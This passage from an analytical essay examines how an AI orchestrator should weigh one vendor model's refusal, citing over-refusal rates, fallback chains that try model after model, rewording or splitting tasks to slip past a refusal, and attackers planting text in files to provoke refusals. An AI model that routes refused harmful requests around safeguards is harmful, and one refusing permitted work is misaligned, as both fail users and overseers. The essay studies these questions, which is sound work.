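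Whether to go ahead also depends on the stakes. Suppose a useful answer is worth $100 and a harmful one does $1,000 of damage. Answering is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below about 9% (odds of 100 to 1,000). Of the two models, only the careful one brings the request under that limit by agreeing to it. If a harmful answer did $100,000 of damage, the limit would be about 0.1%, and answering would have been wrong even before B refused.

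### Where the example could go wrong

The share of requests that are harmful, assumed above to be 2%, varies a great deal between products. If only a company's own security engineers can send requests, perhaps one in 1,000 is harmful, and B's refusal raises the chance that a given request is harmful to 1.8%. On a service where a fifth of such requests are harmful, the same refusal raises it to 82%. B sets its safeguards for all its customers, while the orchestrator serves one company, so they can reasonably reach different conclusions about the same request.

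The example also assumes that B can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, which it may not be able to do with the suspicious file. If it can't, B would refuse analysts and criminals equally often, so the two shares in the formula would be equal and the refusal would not change the chance of harm. The orchestrator would learn only that B tends to refuse requests involving malware. This seriously limits the argument, because so much security work can serve either attack or defence. A refusal is better evidence when the harm is clear from the request itself, as with the employee who wanted a program to steal a colleague's passwords.

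The assumption of independent errors is probably wrong too. Vendors train their models on much of the same text, and the same alarming words can mislead several models, so a second refusal is much weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose C refuses 97% of the harmful requests that B refused and 40% of the harmless ones. If C also refuses, the chance that the request is harmful is 47%, whereas with independent errors it would be 87%.

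Similarities between B and C don't necessarily weaken the evidence from C's agreement to do the task. With the same figures, C's agreement lowers the chance of harm to about 2%, because C accepts so few of the harmful requests that B caught. If C shares only B's false alarms and still accepts 10% of the harmful requests, the chance is about 6%. To know which case applies, a company would have to test both models on the same requests, since comparing their overall refusal rates isn't enough.

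Finally, the calculation assumes that C receives the same request as B and wasn't selected because it agreed. If someone rewords the request to hide the reason B refused, C's agreement is evidence about a different request. If the gateway tries ten models and reports only the one that agreed, that agreement is much weaker evidence than the table suggests.

### Measured error rates

The early benchmarks for mistaken refusals are now mostly of historical interest. The first, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones. OR-Bench followed with 80,000 prompts. As Weidener and colleagues recount, when 32 models were tested on OR-Bench, those with stronger safety training also tended to refuse more harmless requests.

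In August 2026 Jordan found that six current models from three vendors refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest. They refused 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer collection. On the hard part of OR-Bench, Anthropic's classifiers blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Refusal rates for harmful prompts ranged from 59.7% to 98.4%.

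These figures can replace the invented 5% in the example. If B refuses 0.4% of harmless requests, its refusal raises the chance that the request is harmful from 2% to 82%. If B refuses 23.6% of them, the combined figure for Opus 5, the chance rises to about 7%, and at 45.2% to only 4%. B's success at catching harmful requests matters less. If B catches 59.7% of them instead of 90%, and still mistakenly refuses 5% of harmless ones, the chance falls from 27% to about 20%.

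None of these is the rate for ordinary traffic, because the benchmarks use prompts chosen to look alarming. But the requests that models refuse in practice tend to look alarming too. For the suspicious file, the relevant rate is how often B refuses harmless malware analysis, which could be high even if B almost never refuses harmless requests overall. Campbell and colleagues' figure for malware analysis was 34.3%, on models from 2024.

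Weidener and colleagues use Youden's J to measure how well a model separates risky requests from benign ones. It is the share of risky requests the model refuses minus the share of benign requests it refuses. A model that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that refuses nothing. In the invented example, B scores 0.85 and the lenient C scores 0.19.

In a May 2026 test, xAI's Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest overall refusal rate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions without being any better at catching risky requests. Three of the 19 models refused more than half of the benign prompts. Even if one of those three refused every harmful request, its refusal would at most double the odds that a task is harmful, raising a 2% chance to less than 4%.

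A high J (the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones) does not by itself make a refusal strong evidence of harm. A model that refuses 80% of harmful requests and 1.3% of harmless ones has a J of 0.787. If 2% of all requests are harmful, a request this model refuses has a 56% chance of being harmful. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and 20.3% of harmless ones has the same J, but a request it refuses has only a 9% chance of being harmful. An orchestrator's developers therefore need both rates to interpret a refusal.

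The riskiest group of requests in this benchmark also isn't a group of harmful requests. One prompt asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, and such a protein might help to neutralise the toxin. The scores measure how strongly a model reacts to a dangerous subject, which is not quite the same as how well it recognises a dangerous request.

### How far models agree

*There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, a study by Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues for the NDSS 2026 security conference, draws on more than 700,000 replies from 15 models to 1,118 sensitive questions and statements in 13 languages. They contacted the online models through connections in 12 countries. They counted a reply as moderated if the model refused, but also if it was evasive, left things out, gave false information or buried its answer in warnings.

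By this broad measure, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 moderated 20.6% of its replies and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku moderated 38.4%. The models differed most on a set of German queries about sexuality, where Haiku moderated 54.4% and GPT-4.1 6.9%.

These rates cover whole sets of queries, so they don't measure how often two models agree about a particular query. Two models that each moderate 30% of a set could be moderating the same queries or entirely different ones. But the gap between two models' rates is the smallest share of queries they could have treated differently. On the German set, Haiku and GPT-4.1 must have differed on roughly 47 of every 100 queries, and could have differed on as many as 61.

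The models also shared a pattern, moderating on average about 70% of the generally unsafe queries, such as how to build a bomb, 53% of the hate speech and 17% of the political queries. This is a reason to doubt that their refusals are independent. The large gaps between models on particular subjects suggest that the choice of C can matter as much as C's answer.

The study counts more than refusals as moderation. The models refused only about 8.5% of the hate speech outright, and most of the other moderation was milder. In one example from Lipphardt and colleagues, the reply strongly disagreed with an insult to gay people, which many readers would consider a perfectly good answer. The models are from early 2025, so their rates are out of date.

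Mild moderation, where a model hedges but still gives some help, is a problem for the orchestrator because the example allows only agreement or refusal. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 models responded this way to the riskiest protein-design requests. If C does the same, its agreement may mean that it, too, had doubts about the request.

### The reason for the refusal

In the example, every refusal is an attempt to prevent harm, but some refusals, such as Anthropic's `frontier_llm` refusals, protect the vendor's business. If B refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often because either kind would help a competitor, the chance of harm is still 2% after it refuses.

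State censorship can have the same effect. On queries about religion in China, Lipphardt and colleagues found that the online service of the Chinese company DeepSeek moderated 41.4% of its replies, compared with 1.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The figure fell to about 24% when they ran DeepSeek's model on their own machines, so some of the moderation seems to come from the model itself and some from the online service. Chinese law is a likely cause, though the study can't rule out others. A student who gets such a refusal learns something about which subjects the authorities restrict, but very little about whether an answer would hurt anyone.

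Anthropic's billing rules suggest which of its refusals deserve the most weight. When a classifier blocks a request before the model has written anything, Anthropic charges for the request only if the category is `bio`, `frontier_llm` or `reasoning_extraction`. It says it measured low volumes of false positives in these categories as of September 2026. It doesn't charge for `cyber`, `general_harms` or refusals without a category. A `bio` refusal is therefore probably better evidence against a task than a `cyber` refusal, which is the likely kind for the engineer's file.

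This clue may be unreliable for several reasons. Anthropic made the measurement itself, and a low number of false positives could simply mean that few customers ask about biology. In May, Weidener and colleagues found that the odds of a refusal on their protein-design prompts were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others, though they tested earlier models. A classifier can also be accurate without detecting any danger to the public. For example, a classifier for the `frontier_llm` category may correctly identify work on a competing model every time.

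A refusal with no category could have any of these motives, so the orchestrator has to average over them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of B's uncategorised refusals are about harm and the other half protect B's business. If the task has a 27% chance of being harmful in the first case and a 2% chance in the second, the overall chance is 14.5%. Such a refusal is hard to interpret because nobody outside B knows the real proportions.

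### What vendor B could see

B often has less information than the orchestrator. B received only a file and a request to examine it, while the orchestrator may also have information showing that the file came from the company's own server and that a security engineer asked about it. B didn't have this evidence, which can reasonably outweigh its refusal.

A refusal may also depend more on the setting than on the task. Weidener and colleagues tested five models with four alternative system prompts, the standing instructions a developer places before a user's request. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for the Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the others. Location can also matter. Lipphardt and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated more than half of the German political statements they sent from India, but about 29% of those they sent from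 Brazil.

Sometimes B knows more than the orchestrator. Its agent may have found something in a file that the orchestrator forwarded without reading. B also receives requests from many customers and might recognise a file from an attack on one of them.

The orchestrator can even cause the difference by splitting a task. If it divides a harmful job into ten parts, nine may look harmless, and only the agent that receives the tenth can tell what the job is for. The nine agreements are poor evidence that the job is safe, and the single refusal deserves most of the weight. An orchestrator should therefore compare what the agent that refused saw with what the other agents saw before it discounts the refusal.

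### What model guidelines say about other agents

In the running example, the orchestrator runs on vendor A's model, so A's guidelines affect how the orchestrator treats a refusal from B. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published their guidelines.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, distinguishes principals, whose instructions Claude normally gives weight to, from everyone else. The principals are Anthropic, the operator that builds a product on Claude, and the user. When Claude directs other copies of itself as subagents, it should treat what they return as "conversational inputs", like search results and documents, and treat any instructions in that material as information rather than commands. Claude should be courteous to other agents that aren't its principals, but it doesn't have to obey them and may be suspicious of one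 that shows ill intent.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) reaches a similar position by ranking authority. OpenAI's fundamental rules come first, then its system messages, then the developer, then the user. Tool messages have no authority by default, and B's refusal would normally reach an orchestrator as a tool message. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an October 2025 clarification that a model may sometimes treat a relevant tool output as having implicit authority if that fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. The notes for the August 2026 revision list no change to the treatment of other agents. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the ranking, names OpenAI, developers and users as sources of instructions.

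Anthropic's passages on other agents and OpenAI's on delegation don't discuss an agent that refuses a task. Their general rules imply that the orchestrator should weigh the first agent's refusal as evidence but doesn't have to obey it. Under the same rules, the second agent's agreement can't authorise anything, because it is also only a message from another agent.

Anthropic says Claude can be less wary of text in a user's message that is supposedly from the operator or Anthropic if following it would make Claude more cautious rather than less. By analogy, Claude could heed a refusal more readily than a message urging it to continue. The analogy is weaker in malware analysis, where attackers can plant text in files to provoke refusals, and an orchestrator that always gave in to caution would help them.

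OpenAI is more specific about delegation. A model must stay within the scope it has agreed with the user and make sure that subagents and third parties do the same, including when someone tells them to stop. If it can't finish a task within that scope, it should tell the user and ask for approval. OpenAI also counts delegating to a subagent as a side effect that the model should control. If the engineer has approved only B for the work, an orchestrator following these rules should ask before sending the file to C.

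### What the orchestrator could do next

The orchestrator can start by rereading the request and the reply, which takes little effort. It can check whether B refused or only hit a technical limit, which category it gave, and whether the file contains text addressed to an AI model. The orchestrator can also consider the whole job instead of only the part it gave to B.

If the request still looks ambiguous, the orchestrator can ask for context that would change the starting probability. For the suspicious file, it could look for an open security incident, a record that the engineer is responsible for the server, or written authorisation.

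The orchestrator should tell the user about the refusal even if it thinks B was wrong. It can report which agent refused, what reason it gave and what work remains undone. The engineer may see at once that the refusal was a mistake, or may know something about the file that makes it more worrying. A malicious user would also learn of the refusal, but would usually notice the missing work anyway. The orchestrator can leave out details that would help someone get past B's safeguards.

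When the user might be the problem, as when an employee wants a colleague's passwords, someone else should decide whether B was right. The orchestrator can send the original request and B's reply to a security lead or another person the company has named in advance. This takes time and can't work for every refusal, so a company would have to reserve it for subjects where a mistake would do serious harm.

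The orchestrator should stop if the possible damage is so great that even a small chance of it is unacceptable, or if nobody can supply the missing context. It then needs to report that the file has not been examined.

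## Whether one refusal should bind the rest of the chain

An orchestrator that treats vendor B's refusal as evidence can still decide to continue the task. Refusal binding would remove that choice by barring every other model in the system from a task once one model had refused it. The main reason for such a rule is how a system behaves without it.

### Weakest-link permissiveness

A system that may try many models tends to allow whatever its most permissive model allows. This weakest-link permissiveness appears even when every model is careful. In a hypothetical example, a gateway can reach five models, and each independently accepts 10% of harmful requests. All five refuse a harmful request 59% of the time (0.9^5), so a gateway that tries them all gets an answer the other 41%. In general, if N models each accept independently with probability p, the chance that at least one accepts is 1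 − (1 − p)^N.

Giving every model a veto has the opposite effect. If all five models must agree before the system acts, it blocks almost all harmful requests, but it also blocks 23% of harmless ones because at least one model mistakenly refuses them. A majority vote works far better than either rule.

| Rule | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One model decides alone | 10% | 5% |
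| Any of five may accept | 41% | Almost none |
| Any of five may veto | 0.001% | 23% |
| At least three of five must accept | 0.9% | 0.1% |

The majority vote only works this well if the models make different mistakes, and models trained on much of the same text probably don't. Suppose 8% of harmful requests are so well disguised that all five models accept them, and each model independently accepts about 2.2% of the rest, so each still accepts 10% overall. A user who tries all five models then succeeds with about 18% of harmful requests instead of 41%. But the majority vote lets through about 8%, roughly nine times as many as if the models' mistakes were independent, and only slightly fewer than the 10% a single model accepts. It also requires paying five vendors and showing all of them the file.

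Real lists are unlikely to contain five equally careful models. If four are careful but the fifth accepts 80% of harmful requests, a gateway that tries all five gets an answer to 87% of them. Adding a careful model to such a list never makes it safer, because its refusal doesn't stop the other models from answering.

The 23% figure applies when all five agents take part, for example when an orchestrator gives each one a share of the job and each sees enough of it to refuse. On an ordinary fallback list, a binding refusal would stop the gateway from trying another model. The gateway would send the task to the second model only if the first was down, so the system would have the error rates of a single model.

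### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the same problem among people. In their model, several people can each take an action that affects everyone. Each wants to act only if the action would do good, and each estimates its value with some random error. A harmful action still happens if just one person overestimates its value enough to think it would do good. They call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, which many others could have done but hadn't.

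Suppose the action's true value is −1 and the errors in people's estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of mistaking the action for a good one, and with four people the chance that somebody acts is about 50%. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased and the average estimate is about right, because the highest estimate determines whether somebody acts.

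Under the proposed remedy, a principle of conformity, each person becomes less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. One way to do this is to imagine being the only person in favour and consider what that would imply about one's own estimate. In a worked example by Bostrom and colleagues, a person deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero, but the threshold should rise to 0.54 with two people and to 1 with four.

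When a gateway sends vendor C a request that B has refused, it looks the same as any other request, so C doesn't know about the refusal. C ought to be more careful with these requests, since in the earlier probability example, 27% of the requests B refused were harmful, compared with 2% of all requests.

The analogy holds in several respects. One acceptance is enough, the models judge separately, and nobody can take back an answer once the user has it. The analogy also explains why fallback is useful. A few overcautious people do no damage if someone else takes the beneficial action, and C can likewise make up for B's mistaken refusals.

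The two cases differ in other respects. The people in the model all care about the common good, whereas a vendor may refuse to protect its business or to obey a censor. The model also assumes that the action has the same value whoever takes it, but a strong AI's answer can do far more damage than a weak one's. Finally, a gateway that retries refused requests is searching for an agent that will accept them, which makes the problem worse than the model suggests.

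The curse is not an argument for giving every model a veto. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same problem arises in reverse when any one member of a group can block an action, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can, because the outcome then depends on the most pessimistic member's estimate. If one refusal bound the rest of the chain, the chain would be biased towards refusing instead of answering.

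It is also unclear whether the curse needs a remedy. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a critical reply, emphasizes a concession by Bostrom and his co-authors that history does not clearly support their principle. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, discuss Galileo, who on their principle should perhaps have obeyed the Church and dropped his astronomy. They suggest that past scholars may have been much too deferential to authority, in which case the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. Removing the curse while the deference remained would then have made things worse.

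A lenient vendor at the end of the list corrects a shared bias if vendors as a group refuse too much malware analysis, but adds to the harm if they refuse too little dangerous biology. A single rule on whether one refusal binds the rest of the chain will therefore be wrong for some subjects.

### The case for refusal binding

The argument for binding has three premises:

1. B's refusal carries information about the task.
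2. The orchestrator, the gateway and the models they call act together as one agent.
3. Splitting a task among vendors should not change what the system may do.

If B were the company's only vendor, its refusal would normally be final. The premises are supposed to show that it should also be final when the company has five vendors.

A refusal usually carries information, which justifies giving it some weight but not making it binding. A binding rule would still block the task after the engineer had supplied proof of authority that B never saw. Models also sometimes answer a request they refused a moment earlier, so the rule would occasionally prohibit a task because of a chance refusal.

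Treating the system as one agent is also reasonable, because the engineer talks to one assistant, and the company that built it chose the vendors and uses the results. If the assistant writes malware, the company is responsible even if only the third subcontractor was willing to write it. The system therefore needs one consistent rule about what it will do, but that rule doesn't have to be B's, just as a person can consider a cautious thought and still decide to act.

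B's authority covers only its own model. A builder who turns down a job doesn't stop the owner from hiring someone else, and if the job needs permission, a public authority grants it, not the builder. Usage policies are likewise private rules, and other vendors' customers never agreed to them. If the law forbids a task, the company has to stop whether or not any vendor has refused.

The third premise is the most persuasive. If a company forbids programs that steal passwords, it shouldn't matter whether one agent writes the program or five agents each write a fifth of it. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) reports that, in experiments with models that are now old, combinations produced harmful results much more often than any one model alone. But the misuse did not depend on bypassing any model's safeguards, and a binding refusal has no effect on a harmful job if no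 model refuses its part. Only something that can see the whole job, usually the orchestrator, can apply the company's rule to it.

Refusal binding also violates this premise. A company might use only vendor C, whose agent examines suspicious files without objection, and then add B and put it first on the list. If B refused to examine a file, a binding rule would stop the company from sending it to C, although the task, the law and C's policy haven't changed. The company could regain that option by dropping B. The rule would penalise companies for consulting a careful vendor, and many would respond by consulting only lenient ones.

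### Who would gain a veto

If every refusal bound the whole chain, vendors could block work for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, Anthropic's `frontier_llm` refusals restrict work on competing AI models. If one of these refusals bound the other models in a product, Anthropic would be deciding whether its customer could use a rival's agent to compete with Anthropic. Anthropic could have this power without wanting it, just because its classifier worked as designed.

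A binding rule would also give attackers a veto, since they can plant text in malicious code to make an AI analyst refuse. Today such text stops one model, and the defenders can try another. Under the rule, an attacker could end the whole analysis by triggering a refusal from whichever model in the chain refuses most readily.

State censors would benefit in the same way. Suppose a European news app uses a Chinese vendor's model alongside others, and a reader asks it how people organised a protest in China. If that model refuses, a binding rule would stop every other model in the app from answering. Each added vendor from another censoring country would also remove the subjects that country restricts, for readers everywhere. Letting another vendor's agent take the task after a refusal is no better for actions that cross borders. Bostrom and colleagues note in their 2013 paper that if everyone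 defers to national laws, the country that likes an action most will probably be the one that allows it.

A majority vote among vendors would weaken all of these vetoes, but it is unclear who should vote. The 2013 paper discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak, while the public, which might have welcomed it, would have had no vote. A vote among AI vendors would likewise leave out the users who need an answer and the people it might harm. Bostrom and colleagues also worry that their principle could help already powerful groups act together, and the largest AI vendors are such a group.

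### Microsoft's draft code

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft released a 37-page draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*), which sets out how its own MAI models should behave. *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) explains that an MAI model should fail at its task rather than work around the rules if succeeding would meaningfully violate the code. This principle seems at first to support making one refusal bind the rest of the chain.

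The rules in question are the code's own, and two provisions that Hennis reports keep the principle from applying to other vendors' refusals. Interactions with other AI systems carry no authority by default, so an orchestrator built on an MAI model could weigh B's refusal but wouldn't have to obey it. The code also doesn't apply to other models just because Microsoft uses or hosts them, so an MAI model's refusal wouldn't bind C. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, includes an MAI model, and the code applies to that model but not to the product around it. If Copilot's software passed a refused request to another vendor's model, the code wouldn't apply to that model.

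The principle could still affect delegation. If the orchestrator runs on an MAI model and the code itself forbids the task, asking C to do it would circumvent the rules, so the orchestrator should presumably fail the task instead. It would be following its own rule, whether or not B had refused.

A company could use other parts of the draft to make a refusal binding. The company's policies rank below the code but above the user's preferences. Under the draft, autonomous work also has an agreed stopping condition, after which a model may not continue without renewed authorisation, and a company could make another agent's refusal one of those conditions. The draft does not yet affect Microsoft's models. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Microsoft was not using it in training and planned to publish a revised version towards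 the end of 2026, which would guide its models from 2027.

### Four rules for the suspicious file

Suppose B mistakenly refuses to handle the engineer's suspicious file, and an hour later rightly refuses an employee who asks for a program that steals a colleague's passwords. A company could adopt any of four rules for what happens after a refusal.

| Rule | The suspicious file | The password program | Who has to apply the rule |
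|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals always bind | Nobody examines it | Nobody writes it | The gateway and the orchestrator |
| Refusals never bind | C receives it | C receives the request | Nobody, so C's safeguards have to be enough |
| Only refusals for named grave harms bind | C receives it | C receives the request, unless the list covers it | The product company writes the list and the gateway applies it |
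| A human decides, and C learns of the refusal | C receives it after approval | The reviewer stops it | The orchestrator, the product company and C |

#### Always binding

If every refusal were binding, the gateway would have to recognise each one, including those written as an ordinary polite paragraph. The orchestrator would have to avoid sending C a reworded version or a piece of the same job. Both would need a definition of "the same task". Changing a few words would be enough to get around a narrow definition, while a broad one could mean that B's refusal of one file stops all the company's malware analysis. The company would also have to decide how long a refusal lasts and whether B can withdraw it when the engineer supplies better evidence.

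If the first refusal is mistaken, this rule leaves the file unexamined while the code in it may still be running on the server. The company bears the loss, while B loses at most a fee. A company whose first vendor refused as often as the models that Campbell and colleagues tested would abandon about a third of its malware investigations unless a person took them over.

#### Never binding

If refusals never bind, the company needs no list, no reviewer and no definition of a task. B's mistake about the file delays the task by a few seconds. But when B is right, the password request goes to one model after another until one accepts it or none are left. The outcome then depends on C's safeguards, and C has to judge the request without knowing that B refused it.

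#### Binding for named grave harms

For the most serious harms, asking a second model helps little, so the system might as well stop when B refuses. In the earlier probability example, the request still had a 4% chance of being harmful even after a careful C agreed to do it. That is far too high when a harmful answer could do millions of dollars of damage.

In its default mode, Anthropic's fallback between Claude models already treats refusals in some categories as final. This shows that binding by category is practical, since Anthropic chooses those categories in advance and the software only has to check a label.

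It is a weaker precedent for choosing those categories by how severe the harm is. The only category Anthropic names as having no recommended fallback is `reasoning_extraction`, which covers requests for Claude's internal reasoning, and answering those would not be catastrophic for the public. Anthropic doesn't publish the full routing, so outsiders can't tell whether it treats the most dangerous biology requests the same way.

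When the models come from different vendors, the product company would have to write the list, because no single vendor controls them all. It shouldn't just copy one vendor's prohibitions. Woollacott reports that Microsoft's draft forbids both helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and generating sexually explicit content. A company might reasonably want the weapons rule to bind every model in its product but let each vendor decide its own rule on explicit content.

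The gateway then has to match each vendor's refusal codes to the company's list. Anthropic's `bio` and OpenAI's `bio_policy` appear equivalent, and both cover more than biological weapons. A gateway that merges every refusal into one error type can't apply the rule. Mistakes would mainly harm legitimate researchers, since one mistaken `bio` refusal could stop a vaccine project in every model at once. The researchers would need a way to get the refusal reviewed, such as B's trusted access scheme or an expert the company has appointed.

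#### A human decision

Under the last rule, the orchestrator pauses after a refusal and asks a person. The engineer could review the suspicious file, but the person who made the password request can't be the one to review it, so the product company has to name a reviewer and decide what happens to refused tasks at night. If the reviewer approves, the orchestrator sends the task to C with a note that B refused it and why.

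In the earlier example, B refused 670 of 10,000 requests, and 490 of those were harmless. Reviewing all 670 at five minutes each would take about 56 hours. A reviewer who keeps finding mistaken refusals may soon approve everything without reading it. The company can reduce the number of reviews by approving some kinds of work in advance, such as the analysis of files from its own servers.

The first remedy that Bostrom and colleagues suggest for the unilateralist's curse is to share information and reasoning, which here would include telling C about the refusal. As with a change of auditor, a note about the refusal is most useful if it gives a reason that C can check. The vendors have no standard field for such a note, so the orchestrator would have to put it in the prompt, where C's model might take it as a reason to refuse. Unless C trains its model to use the note as evidence, companies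 that disclose earlier refusals could be refused more often than companies that don't.

#### Choosing a rule

The best default seems to be to have a person decide whether a refused task goes to another agent, and to make refusals binding only for a short list of grave harms. Making every refusal binding would give too much power to the most cautious model, while never doing so would let through whatever the company's most lenient vendor accepts. This approach takes more work than a plain fallback list and is probably worthwhile only for products that can do real damage. A company that sells a recipe app could reasonably send most refused tasks to the next model.

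The product company has to make this choice, because it is the only party that can instruct the orchestrator, configure the gateway and appoint a reviewer. It could keep its fallback list for outages but stop ordinary refusals from triggering it. When B refused the engineer's file, the orchestrator would find that the company had already approved this kind of work and send the file to C with a note. The password request would go to the security lead, who could recognize the problem without a second model.

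## The objection that someone else will comply

A security lead can stop the company's own system from writing the password program, but the employee can go home, download an open-weight model and ask again. If a refused user can always do this, it may seem pointless to keep the gateway from trying vendor C. The full objection is:

1. Anyone can get an open-weight model that does the refused task about as well as vendor B's agent.
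2. People can make such a model refuse almost nothing.
3. Someone who wants a harmful answer will use that model once B refuses.
4. Honouring B's refusal therefore prevents no harm.
5. It still costs honest users time, and sometimes the answer itself.

According to this objection, the system should send refused tasks to the next model because some other model will comply anyway. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, made a similar point about hacking, agreeing with the cybersecurity agencies of five English-speaking countries that nobody could now keep powerful offensive tools from malicious people. The objection also assumes that refused users will switch to another model, which is easy to overlook. Some people may not use a model even if it is available to everyone.

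### Where the argument comes from

The objection is about marginal risk, the harm an action adds to what would have happened without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed a framework for measuring how much open-weight models increase deliberate misuse beyond what closed models and older tools, such as web search, already make possible. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) traces the idea to an earlier policy brief and lists the framework's six steps. The analyst describes the threat, estimates the existing risk, examines the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how hard that added risk would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainty.

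Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven kinds of misuse and found that most earlier studies had not made this comparison clearly. They judged the marginal risk low in some cases, including automated searches for software flaws, but found too little evidence to tell in several others. The models of early 2024 were also much weaker than today's.

They asked how much risk open models add to closed ones. Someone who raises this objection reverses the comparison and asks how much a closed vendor's answer adds now that open models exist. If each side uses the other as its baseline, both can truthfully report no marginal risk while the harm continues. For example, if either of two models would help a criminal equally well, only withdrawing both would stop the criminal.

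The objection is strongest when it refers to an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, because nobody can withdraw it. It is a much weaker reason to ask C, because C's vendor can still refuse. If B and C each comply because the other would, a harmful request succeeds that they could have stopped by both refusing.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what cheap, accessible tools can do. But it warns that a comparison made at release isn't enough, because further training can later weaken a model's safeguards, and it calls for new evaluations when defined triggers occur. A vendor that relaxed its refusals because an open model had matched its own would likewise have to repeat the comparison whenever it released a stronger one.

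### How far behind open-weight models are

The claim about refusals is largely true. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. Other open-weight models refuse many requests at release, but people with the weights can often easily remove the training that makes them refuse.

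The claim of equal capability is more doubtful. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows daily until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores sooner with private models.

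A model three months behind the leader can be nearly equal to it. In October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the testing company Artificial Analysis had scored Kimi at 55, above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and below only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Claude Fable 5.2 has since taken the lead, with 368 on Raschka's index.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was about as good in October as the leading closed models had been in spring. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives scores of 160 for GLM-5.3, 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April, and 171 for the two current leaders. It warns that some scores come from only a few tests. The comparison predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so the gap may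 now be smaller.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a similar gap in July. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks. In one simulation, the model must complete 32 steps to take over a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was further behind on the simulated attacks than on the short tasks, although AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because there were fewer of them. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

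Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results for other abilities, including one for working out how furniture fits together.

| Source | Ability | Lag | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General | 93 days | December 2026 |
| Epoch AI | General, average since January | 4 months | May 2026 |
| Lee and Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | October 2026 |
| AISI | Short cybersecurity tasks | 4 months | July 2026 |
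| AISI | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months | July 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | About 7 months | September 2026 |

Public benchmarks may make open-weight models look better than they are. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI recently gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

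These figures all compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. Vendor B's agent may run on an older or smaller model that an open-weight model has already matched. If so, the claim of equal capability is true of B, though not of the leading vendors.

### When the gap matters

The gap between B's more capable model and open-weight models protects people only from tasks that open-weight models can't do. These models can already write a simple program for stealing passwords, so B's refusal to write one adds little protection.

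Finding unknown flaws in well-defended software is different, because a stronger model may succeed where a weaker one fails. If the closed vendors refuse attackers but help defenders, the defenders can use the stronger models first. AISI describes this gap as time to prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards. The gap is short and helps only if defenders fix flaws while it lasts. It also has to be renewed, since GLM-5.3 has almost reached the level of the closed models that alarmed security agencies in April.

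Open-weight models can already produce some serious attacks. Software makers sometimes publish the code that repairs a flaw before users receive the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn such repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks on the versions people were still using. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A refusal from B would add little protection against these attacks, whereas delivering updates faster would remove the opportunity for them.

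Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that a criminal with a working browser attack still needs people to visit a website that contains it. Better help with steps like this from another model could matter even where an open-weight model can write the attack code.

### Why some people stop at a refusal

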